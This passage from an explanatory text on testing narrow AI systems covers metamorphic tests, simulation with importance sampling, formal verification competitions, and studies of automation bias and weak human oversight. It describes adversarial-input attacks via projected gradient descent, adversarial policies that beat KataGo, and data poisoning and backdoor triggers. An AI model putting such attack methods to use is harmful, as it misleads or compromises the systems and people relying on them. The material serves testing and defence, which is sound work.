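2. A program takes real inputs, makes the change, and runs the system on both versions.
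3. The program reports every pair whose answers break the relation.
4. The tester combines or strengthens the changes that caused the largest differences, and runs the test again.

A test of this kind could have revealed a problem with Uber's car before the Tempe crash. The tester simulates a pedestrian crossing the road, then repeats the scene with the pedestrian pushing a bicycle. Both times, the software should predict that the pedestrian's path will cross the road. Uber's software, which lost track of the woman's path whenever it reclassified her, would probably have failed.

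Some relations specify the direction in which an output should change. Collins Aerospace supplied networks that estimate an aircraft component's remaining life, along with requirements that the estimate change in the correct direction when certain sensor readings shift by 5% to 20%.

A system can pass every test of this kind and still be useless. A sepsis score that gave every patient 5% would pass because its answer would never change. The relation being tested may also be wrong. Mirroring a photograph of a cat should not change its label, but mirroring a chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side, an abnormality a doctor would want to know about.

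### Steering a simulation towards rare failures

Simulation can estimate how often a failure will happen, which metamorphic tests do not do. If the failure is rare, the tester can make it more common in the simulation and then correct the estimate to account for the change, a method called importance sampling.

Suppose a simulated car hits a pedestrian only if the pedestrian steps out suddenly, which happens in 1 encounter in 1,000, and the camera misses them at that moment, which happens 1 time in 100. If these events are independent, the probability of a collision is 1 in 100,000, and 10,000 ordinary runs would probably contain none. The tester instead makes each event happen in half of the runs, so that about a quarter of runs end in a collision. Each collision then gets a weight, its real probability divided by its probability in the simulation:

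(0.001 / 0.5) × (0.01 / 0.5) = 0.00004

A quarter of the runs, each with a weight of 0.00004, gives an estimate of 0.25 × 0.00004 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. A few hundred runs are enough for a reasonable estimate.

Testers usually don't know in advance which conditions cause a collision, so they let the simulation find them.

1. They specify how often each condition occurs on real roads, such as speeds, lighting and pedestrians' movements.
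2. They choose a measure of how close a run came to failure, such as the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian.
3. They simulate a batch of runs, keep the tenth with the smallest distances, and draw the next batch from similar conditions.
4. When many runs end in a collision, they stop adjusting the conditions, simulate a final batch and weight each collision as above.

The estimate depends on the frequencies in step 1 and on the simulator. If the simulator has perfect sensors, steering cannot find a failure caused by glare. Steering can also concentrate on one kind of failure and miss another. For example, a search that moves towards pedestrians at night may never return to low sun. Its estimate will then be too low, and nothing in the results will show this. Starting several searches from different conditions reduces this risk but does not remove it.

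### Searching as an attacker would

An adversarial input is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a system give a wrong answer. A test for such inputs needs a stated limit on the attacker, because an attacker who could change anything would replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. The limit should cover what the attacker knows, such as the model's weights, and what they can change. A common limit for images lets the attacker change each pixel value by at most 1/255 of the full brightness range, which people can hardly see.

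The standard search is projected gradient descent. For each pixel value, the tester's program calculates whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's error. It moves every value a small step in the direction that increases the error, brings any that exceed the limit back within it, and repeats this many times from different random starting points.

Tiny changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. VGGNet-16, a well-known image classifier, takes 150,528 pixel values. Suppose a much simpler model just multiplied each value by a weight of +0.001 or −0.001 and added up the results. An attacker who moved every value by 1/255 in the worst direction would shift the sum by

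150,528 × 0.001 / 255 ≈ 0.59

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the sum by about 0.0015, nearly 400 times less. A model can therefore pass any number of random-noise tests and still fail against an attacker.

When a search finds a failure, it produces an input that anyone can check. Finding none is much weaker evidence, because a better search might have succeeded. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of problems that each contain an adversarial input, deliberately hidden where projected gradient descent has difficulty finding it. A search's result also applies only to changes within its stated limit, so a search over faint changes to a road sign gives no information about the effect of stickers on it.

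This test deserves more weight when the people supplying the inputs may be trying to make the system fail. The owner of a spam filter has to plan for the worst message a spammer can construct, whereas a sepsis score uses blood results that patients don't manipulate.

### Superhuman Go programs with a bad worst case

The board game Go is a favourable test of the idea that a system becomes hard to attack once it is good enough, because the best programs are far stronger than any human and have trained against an opponent all along. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their attack programs could only make legal moves. During training, they could query a copy of KataGo's network but had no access to its weights.

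The first attack program won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search (without looking ahead). It won by getting KataGo to pass too early under the scoring rules used for computer Go. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still affect the result, and the program lost all 1,000 games against the repaired version.

Repeating the search against the repaired KataGo revealed a different weakness, in how it judges large groups of stones that form a ring. KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the group.

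| KataGo version | Positions searched per move | Games won by the attack program |
|---|---|---|
| With the passing rule | None | 100% of 1,048 |
| With the passing rule | 4,096 | 95.7% of 1,052 |
| Without the passing rule | 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| Without the passing rule | 10 million | 72% of 50 |
| Later version, trained on ring positions | 32 | 0% of 50 |
| The same, after further training of the attack program | 4,096 | 47% of 400 |
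| The same, after further training of the attack program | 100,000 | 17.5% of 40 |

Looking further ahead helped KataGo, but it still lost most of its games when it searched 10 million positions per move. A search that large takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

The attack program loses to human amateurs and beats KataGo only because it exploits a specific weakness. Other superhuman Go programs share this weakness. Without further training, the attack program won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

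KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. This stopped the existing attack program almost completely. But after further training against the new version, the program used a slightly different form of the same attack to win nearly half its games against KataGo, even with KataGo searching enough to play at a superhuman level.

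*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made positions, several rounds of attack and retraining, and a different kind of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attack programs beat all three. Most of the new attacks again involved ring-shaped groups.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. They also found that an attacker needed more computing power for each gain in win rate against the retrained KataGo than against the original, so a lot more of this training might eventually make attacks impractical. Their results still show that worst-case safety cannot be inferred from average skill, since KataGo could be beaten even though few narrow systems exceed human ability by as much. A test of a defence should include a new search for attacks on the defended system. A developer who had rerun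 only the old attack would have seen 0 wins in 50 games and concluded that the problem was solved.

### Attacks on the training data

The 2025 taxonomy of machine learning attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides attacks on predictive systems into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. Evasion attacks use adversarial inputs against a finished model. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training data. The attacker may want to make the model worse in general, make it fail on particular inputs, or plant a backdoor, which is a pattern that triggers a wrong answer whenever it appears in an input. Privacy attacks extract information about the training data or the model.

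A backdoor is hard to find by testing, because the model works normally until the trigger appears. A random hold-out set may not reveal other forms of poisoning either, since its records come from the same contaminated source. Systems that learn from the public are the most exposed to poisoning. For example, spammers can mark their own messages as "not spam" and change how the next version of the filter classifies mail.

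The main defences are therefore controls on the data. An operator should record where each batch came from, limit who can add or relabel records, and keep a trusted test set that outsiders cannot influence. Before releasing a retrained model, the operator can compare it with the previous version on that set and investigate any group of inputs whose answers have changed. Keeping the old version and its data also lets staff remove a bad batch and train again.

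### Proving a property of a collision-avoidance network

The searches described so far can find failures but can't prove that there are none. Formal verification can prove this for a precisely stated property of a fixed network. Its best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A prototype used 45 small neural networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Each network takes five numbers describing the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft, and returns a score for each of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

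The networks should never give "clear of conflict" the lowest score when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. To make this property precise, engineers specify a range for each of the five inputs, such as distance. Together, the ranges form a five-dimensional box containing infinitely many possible inputs, so no test can try them all.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a solver for such questions. Each neuron in these networks calculates a weighted sum z and then applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Fixing which neurons receive a positive sum ("on") and which a negative one ("off") reduces the network to linear equations and inequalities, which computers can solve quickly. But 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical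 Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the main obstacle for solvers that split every neuron into two cases.

Reluplex postpones the splitting, as *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains in an account of the method.

1. The solver looks for a counterexample, an input inside the box for which "clear of conflict" does get the lowest score. It treats the sum entering each neuron and the number leaving it as separate unknowns.
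2. It solves the linear part of the problem first. At this stage, a neuron may have an input of −2 and an output of 3, which is impossible in the real network.
3. It repairs such neurons one at a time by changing the input or the output. One repair can upset another neuron, so the solver may have to repeat the process.
4. If a neuron keeps needing repairs, the solver splits the problem into one case with the neuron on and one with it off.
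5. If every neuron ends up consistent, the solver has found a real counterexample. If every case leads to a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property is proved.

*DeepSafe* (2017), which used Reluplex to look for regions where a classifier's answer is stable, reports that the solver can often skip many of the neurons' on-off conditions. These conditions cause most of the difficulty, so skipping them saves a lot of time.

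Katz and colleagues proved the property about approaching aircraft and most of the others they tried, on networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. The solver also found counterexamples to some properties. Runs took from seconds to days, and some did not finish.

### Why no method is fast on every network

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as a large family of well-known problems. One of them, 3-SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, with conditions such as "a or b or not c". Nobody knows a method that solves every 3-SAT problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

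A programmer can turn any such puzzle into a network. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The neuron

ReLU(c − a − b)

returns 1 if c is true and both a and b are false, which is the only way to violate "a or b or not c". Otherwise it returns 0. With one such neuron for each condition, the sum of their outputs is 0 exactly when the choice satisfies every condition.

A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so the programmer needs to exclude fractions. For x between 0 and 1, the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 only if x is exactly 0 or exactly 1. The puzzle has a solution exactly when all these expressions and the sum of violations can be 0 at once. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle, so verification is at least as hard as 3-SAT. It also belongs to the same family, because a computer can quickly check the right on-off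 pattern once somebody names it.

The result is about the hardest networks. In practice, many neurons are always on or always off within the box, so a verifier does not need to split them.

### Bounds that are correct but too loose

To find out which neurons can switch, a verifier calculates the range of values each neuron can take. The simplest way is interval arithmetic. Suppose x₁ lies in [0.4, 0.6] and x₂ in [0.1, 0.3], and a neuron calculates ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The smallest difference is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and the largest is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Both are positive, so the ReLU changes nothing and the output lies in [0.1, 0.5].

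Now suppose the next layer subtracts the output of an identical neuron. The two outputs are always equal, so the true result is always 0. But interval arithmetic keeps only the two ranges and loses the fact that the neurons move together. It calculates

[0.1 − 0.5, 0.5 − 0.1] = [−0.4, 0.4]

This bound is sound, meaning it contains every value the output can take. But it can't show whether the output stays below 0.2, even though it does. An engineer who treated "not proved" as "unsafe" would reject a network that works.

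One remedy is to split the box. If the verifier divides the range of x₁ into quarters and the range of x₂ into halves, it gets eight boxes, each with a bound of [−0.15, 0.15], which proves the property. Splitting is practical for ACAS Xu, where halving all five input ranges gives only 32 boxes, but not for an image with thousands of pixel values.

Another remedy is to carry formulas forward instead of ranges. Since x₁ − x₂ is always positive here, each neuron's output is exactly x₁ − x₂, and subtracting one formula from the other gives 0. If a neuron's sum z can be negative or positive, no single linear formula is exact, so the verifier encloses the ReLU between straight lines. For example, if z is in [−0.2, 0.4], ReLU(z) is at most (2/3)(z + 0.2). If the result is still too loose, the verifier splits the neuron into an "on" and an "off" case and calculates tighter bounds for each. This combination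 is called branch and bound, and the leading tools run it on graphics processors.

### What verifiers can handle now

Researchers have compared tools for verifying neural networks in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the July 2026 edition. Its main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Tools earned 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

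| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Share of problems settled | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78% | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46% | 14 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic program that the organisers can use as a baseline. It runs projected gradient descent, then calculates bounds without splitting. It settled nearly half of the problems, which suggests that engineers without special expertise can already get useful results.

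The participating teams voted on which sets of problems to include, and the people who proposed the problems chose the properties and time limits, so the 94% doesn't measure the share of real networks that a verifier could handle. The networks vary widely in size. ACAS Xu has about 13,000 weights per network, and the limit is now 116 seconds per property, whereas some of the original runs took days. VGGNet-16 has 138 million weights, but some of its 18 problems allow only a single pixel to change. The two vision transformers, a more modern type of image network, have fewer than 80,000 weights each and classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

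Proofs are harder to get when the attacker is allowed larger changes, and training a network to be provable lowers its accuracy. One group of networks in the competition classifies small photographs into ten categories. With changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value, one network was right on 83.5% of unaltered images and provably right under every allowed change on 66.0%. A network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255 scored 57.2% and 35.5%.

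Time limits also affect these figures. A wider version of the 2/255 network was more accurate on unaltered images, at 85.4%, but provably right on only 60.3%. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of images for the wider network and 6.6% for the narrower one. If all the unfinished cases turned out to be safe, the wider network would be provably right on more images, 74.6% compared with 72.6%. The published figures therefore can't show which network is harder to attack.

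Verifiers can contain bugs themselves. Nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems, so the organisers notice a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The table may therefore undercount wrong answers. To catch more of them, the competition includes networks made from 3-SAT puzzles with known answers. The competition recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck, but an independent check of it is especially desirable because its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. A long-term aim is to require every tool to produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

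Rounding also causes difficulty, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while the finished software rounds them. An input very close to the boundary may count as a counterexample on one computer and not on another. The 2026 rules specify the software used to check counterexamples, which makes the verdicts repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues say the verdicts still depend on that software.

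### Does a proof cover enough?

The main objection to formal verification is that a proof covers only the property somebody wrote down. That property may be specified wrongly, and even a correct one can leave out most of what people care about.

The ACAS Xu property covers a single piece of advice, but whether two aircraft collide also depends on later advice, how quickly they turn, and sensor errors. As Sasaki and colleagues (2026) explain in their report on a sister competition, VNN-COMP checks a network by itself, while their competition checks a controller together with the machine it controls, as each influences the other over time. This is closer to what an operator needs, but it requires a mathematical model of the machine, and the proof is only as reliable as that model.

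For images, a proof usually covers one photograph and all the slightly altered versions of it, so proofs for 200 photographs don't extend to another one. The 66.0% above is an average over test images and, like any held-out result, applies only to images that resemble them. The allowed changes can also be very small. For example, a competition benchmark for indoor robots includes camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre.

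Researchers sometimes verify a substitute for the network in use, and a proof about the substitute does not apply to the original. One benchmark replaces the main part of an object detector with a much smaller network to make verification feasible. Another uses a single network in place of a chain of several.

Defenders of verification can reply that a test also checks only what the tester decided to measure, and only on the inputs tried. A proof covers every input inside the stated box, apart from rounding errors and bugs in the verifier. While the system is running, software can also check whether the current distances, angles and speeds are inside the box and, if not, warn the operator that the proof doesn't apply.

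Engineers can also state a growing range of properties. Most VNN-COMP tools can now read a new format that describes relations between several runs of a network. A developer can therefore turn some metamorphic tests into proofs, for instance by proving that a network's output never falls when a certain input rises.

The reply is convincing for systems like ACAS Xu, which have a few inputs with a clear physical meaning and rules that experts agree on. It is less convincing where nobody can write the desired answer as a formula. A developer could prove that a higher lactate level never lowers a sepsis score, which for a logistic regression only requires checking the sign of one weight. But no verifier can prove that the score finds the patients with sepsis, because that depends on facts about the patients that are not in the network or its inputs.

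## Testing the people who supervise the system

The tests described so far examine software by itself. In use, most narrow systems work alongside a person who is supposed to catch the remaining errors, such as a radiologist who reads the same scan or a driver who watches the road. Operators can measure how often this person notices an error in time, although they often just assume that the person will.

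### What automation leaves to people

Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. In the process plants and cockpits that Bainbridge described, people mostly monitor the automatic controls and take over when the controls fail, and they are bad at both. Bainbridge and later researchers described four difficulties.

Nobody can keep up with the computer's individual decisions, so the supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgment was not good enough to make a decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to overrule the computer's.

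Even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace constant watching, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm stops working.

Bainbridge says little about supervisors' attitudes, which later became the main subject of research. That research covers automation complacency and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to do nothing because it gave no alert, even when other evidence shows that the machine is wrong.

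The last difficulty is loss of skill. Operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual, but they get little practice if they only monitor. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond to an alarm at once cannot do this. Bainbridge also reports a concern that automated plants were relying on supervisors who had learned their skills by running plants manually, experience that later generations would not have.

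AI makes it harder for supervisors to know when to pay attention. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) compare it with an MRI scanner, whose users learn to recognise the signs of a bad scan. If a patient breathes at the wrong moment, the users can see it and pause. A classifier's wrong answer, by contrast, usually looks like a right one, and the classifier may assign it high confidence.

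A tester can distinguish the four difficulties by changing one condition at a time. If reviewers find many more errors when they have unlimited time, the problem is capacity. If they do much worse at the end of a shift than at the start, it is probably attention. Hiding the machine's answer tests attitude, and comparing reviewers' unaided work with their earlier results tests skill.

### Why a better system can be supervised worse

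Suppose a model misses 10% of cancers, and radiologists who read the scans without seeing its answers would find half of those. If the hospital acts on whatever either of them finds, 5% of cancers go undetected. Now suppose the radiologists see the model's answer first, and find only a fifth of the cancers it missed. The final share of missed cancers is

10% × (1 − 0.2) = 8%

The model is exactly as accurate as before, but patients are worse off.

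The same effect can cancel out an improvement to the software. If an update reduces the share of cancers the model misses from 10% to 6%, radiologists will see fewer errors and may trust it more. If they then catch only one in ten of its misses, 5.4% of cancers go undetected, compared with 5% when they read independently of the old model. The effect stops mattering only when the model makes so few errors that it needs no supervisor.

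Human-factors researchers see three ways around this, none of which makes people better at monitoring.

An operator can choose an aid that is obviously imperfect, so that nobody is tempted to leave it unsupervised. This can make sense if the aid draws on information its users don't have, such as reoffending rates among thousands of former prisoners. But Bainbridge cites an experiment in which performance got worse with a computer aid, because users still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. The sepsis score's many false alerts also add work. An imperfect aid may also improve with each update until people start to trust it, and the operator may not notice.

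Another option is to divide the task between software and staff. In 2018, New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which pays for treatment after accidents, was preparing software that could accept a claim but not decline one. It would accept simple claims, such as one for a cut that needed stitches, and pass the others to staff. The staff would still have real decisions to make, and no injured person would lose cover because of a software error. But this only works if the automated part needs no supervision. If staff have to watch it too, they may be more complacent than people who only monitor, because other work competes for their attention. Bainbridge also warns that automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder.

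The third option is to wait until the system makes considerably fewer errors than a good expert. This is hard to prove because establishing a very low error rate takes thousands of labelled cases. And when the system does fail, someone who hasn't practised for years has to take over. Bainbridge suggests that the most successful automated systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training.

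Dividing the task is the most useful of these options for many operators, since they can start with the few cases that the software handles almost perfectly. People will still be responsible for many systems that are good but not reliable enough to run unsupervised, so operators need to know how those people respond to the systems' errors.

### Wrong suggestions in medical images

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system but were chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82%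 and 46%. The right and wrong suggestions came with different mammograms, so harder images may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids this problem because its nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. They were looking for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. Some of the AI's findings were false, such as a harmless widening of an artery marked as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with false findings unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the false finding was on the screen. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The groups were too small to show exactly how much experience protects readers, but together the two experiments cast some doubt on the older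 view that experts are as susceptible as novices.

An AI's failure to mark something can mislead people as much as a false mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a study in the journal Radiology in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to mark a cancer. The readers also looked at these images less often and for less time, which suggests that many had not searched properly, rather than seen the cancer and dismissed it.

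Because the researchers controlled which suggestions people saw, these experiments are good evidence that wrong suggestions cause errors, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens in a clinic. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital should accept from a product, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

### Colonoscopy with AI, and after it

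In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the colon with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspected growths on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Randomised trials show that doctors often do better with AI during colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 20 such trials, in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports similar results from a quasi-randomised trial in Denmark, where patients were not assigned fully at random. Doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of 400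 patients with AI and 46.6% of 395 without it. One likely reason is that a doctor can check a marked spot at once by looking more closely, while a nurse given a sepsis score has no such visual check.

The benefit is less certain in everyday practice. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of non-randomised studies in which AI made no significant difference.

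Budzyń and colleagues studied how regular use of AI affects doctors' work without it. Four Polish centres introduced AI detection software for colonoscopy in late 2021, and afterwards switched it on or off according to the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

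This is a before-and-after comparison. Switching the software on and off by date allows a fair comparison of examinations with and without AI in the same months. But nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI or never to use it, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, lists trends over time, a different mix of patients and the season as possible explanations. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

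The study's data give reasons for caution. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. They did not adjust for workload. The same doctors performed 795 examinations in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those done with AI, so they may have had less time for each patient. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination did not change.

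Pedersen and colleagues used a different design in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
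| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. In the Danish trial, the experts improved significantly and the others did not, so it is hard to predict who will benefit. The Norwegian study found no significant change in either group after the software was removed. But this is also a before-and-after comparison, and inexperienced doctors would probably have improved over those months anyway. Some of them also performed few examinations in the last phase, and one performed only 14. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise.

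The two studies may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once the software is gone. The Polish doctors also continued to do nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, so lack of practice is unlikely to explain such a quick fall. They may have got used to waiting for the software's marks and searched less actively. If so, "deskilling" is a misleading word for the decline, and a few unaided days each week would not prevent it.

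A change like this can also distort a trial in which the same doctors work with and without AI. Suppose they find adenomas in 28% of patients before AI arrives, then in 30% on days with AI and 22% on days without it. The trial will show a gain of 8 percentage points, but only 2 of those points are an improvement on the rate before AI. The other 6 come from the doctors finding adenomas in fewer patients on days without AI than they used to. A trial can avoid this by randomly assigning some centres to start using AI later than others, so that it also includes doctors who have not used it yet.

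People who learn with AI from the start have no earlier skill to lose, but they may fail to acquire it. Buijsman and colleagues describe a study in which students gave better feedback on each other's work with AI prompts and much worse feedback once the prompts were gone. The result was more hopeful in colonoscopy, where *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later independent work than those who had trained without it. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result.

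### A test with seeded errors

An operator can find out how well its own staff catch errors by adding some to their normal work.

1. Collect past cases with known answers for which the system gave, or could plausibly have given, a wrong output. Include false alarms and misses, and both obvious and subtle errors.
2. Show these cases to reviewers among their ordinary ones, at unpredictable times. The reviewers should know that such tests take place but not when. The software must remove the test cases before anyone acts on them.
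3. Record whether the reviewer noticed each error, how long it took, and whether the correction would have come in time.
4. Have reviewers judge the same kinds of cases without the system's output, assigning cases to the two conditions at random.
5. Repeat both parts after several months, with new cases of similar difficulty.

Tests need to compare reviewers' work with and without the AI because people also make mistakes on their own. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study with trainee doctors, counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. Suppose 10 of 30 reviewers give the wrong answer the AI suggested, but 6 of the 30 would have given it without seeing the suggestion. This definition would count all 10 answers as automation bias, although the suggestion accounts for only about 4 of them.

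Small tests give imprecise results. If reviewers catch 24 of 30 seeded errors, the observed rate is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 61% to 92%. If the model misses 10% of cases, the share still missed after review could be from 0.8% to 3.9%. Catching 96 of 120 seeded errors, also 80%, would narrow the interval to about 72% to 87%.

This calculation treats the errors as independent, but they are not if a few people account for most of the misses. Three reviewers given ten errors each might catch 10, 10 and 4. The average is still 80%, but the third reviewer may need help or may have had the worst shift. The operator should look at results for each person and each kind of error before relying on the average.

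Seeding more errors gives a precise answer sooner, but Bainbridge warns against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators will stop trusting it. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 cases a day and the system is wrong once in 200 cases. One seeded error a day would triple the number of errors she encounters. One a week would add only 40%, but ten reviewers would then need three weeks to get through 30 seeded errors. Even at one a week, the test probably makes reviewers more alert than usual, so the measured detection rate is likely to be somewhat too high. Some organizations may welcome the extra alertness, but they then have to keep seeding errors to maintain it.

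Testers should judge response times against a deadline set by the task. The Uber operator in Tempe took the wheel, but only 0.02 seconds before impact. If reviewers catch 24 of 30 errors but correct six of those too late, they have corrected only 18 of 30 in time, or 60%. The average response time would not show this, because it leaves out the errors nobody noticed.

If people's results without the system get worse over several months, they may need more practice. Bainbridge recommends a short period of manual control in each shift or, where this is impossible, a simulator. A simple simulator can teach people how a process behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. If their results without the system stay steady but they catch fewer errors with it on, more practice without it will probably not help. Having reviewers give their own answer before they see the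 system's may work better.

### Do rules requiring human oversight help?

Legislators often respond to doubts about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it, as the EU's AI Act will do for high-risk systems. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policy documents and concluded that such rules can make matters worse.

Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by machines. An agency can get around such a rule by having someone approve every output without checking it. Other policies require that a person be able to overrule the algorithm, but people with this power often use it badly. Police officers in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they really were. American judges frequently overruled recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher towards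 Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. The strictest policies demand "meaningful" oversight, which usually means the person must understand the output. But explanations sometimes make people trust wrong advice more.

Reviewers can correct many of a system's mistakes and still increase the total number of errors by overruling correct outputs. Suppose the system is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. If reviewers correct 20 of these errors but overrule 40 of the 950 correct outputs, the number of errors rises to 70. A seeded-error test therefore also has to count how often reviewers overrule correct outputs.

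Green's larger objection is that a rule can legitimise a system that nobody would otherwise accept. His main example is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court decision that let judges consider COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, when sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required a written list of warnings and left the final decision to judges. Their involvement made the score seem safe but did not make it more accurate. The court upheld the sentence under appeal because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useful only if it changes sentences, in which case it has the influence that worried the court.

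Such rules can also shift blame. Austria's public employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers receive, but called it a mere "second opinion" when criticised. If something goes wrong, the caseworker who approved the output is easy to blame, although managers chose the system and its makers decided how it works.

Green proposes letting agencies use algorithms with oversight, but only after they justify the use in writing, with evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and then obtain public approval. A test with seeded errors could provide part of that evidence.

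His conclusion that people cannot reliably perform oversight fairly summarizes much of the research, but it is too broad to apply to every system. He himself mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Doctors using detection software in colonoscopies often do better than doctors without it. People seem most useful when they can check an output against information the system did not use, or look at the evidence again in more detail.

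There are also good reasons to leave some decisions to people. No specification covers every case, and an official can consider circumstances that a form leaves out. Bainbridge regards people as impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises her field for treating variation in how people work as a fault to eliminate, and argues that few of the field's usual solutions would work without it. On this view, a hospital that judges nurses only by how closely they follow a score may lose the adjustments that make the score usable.

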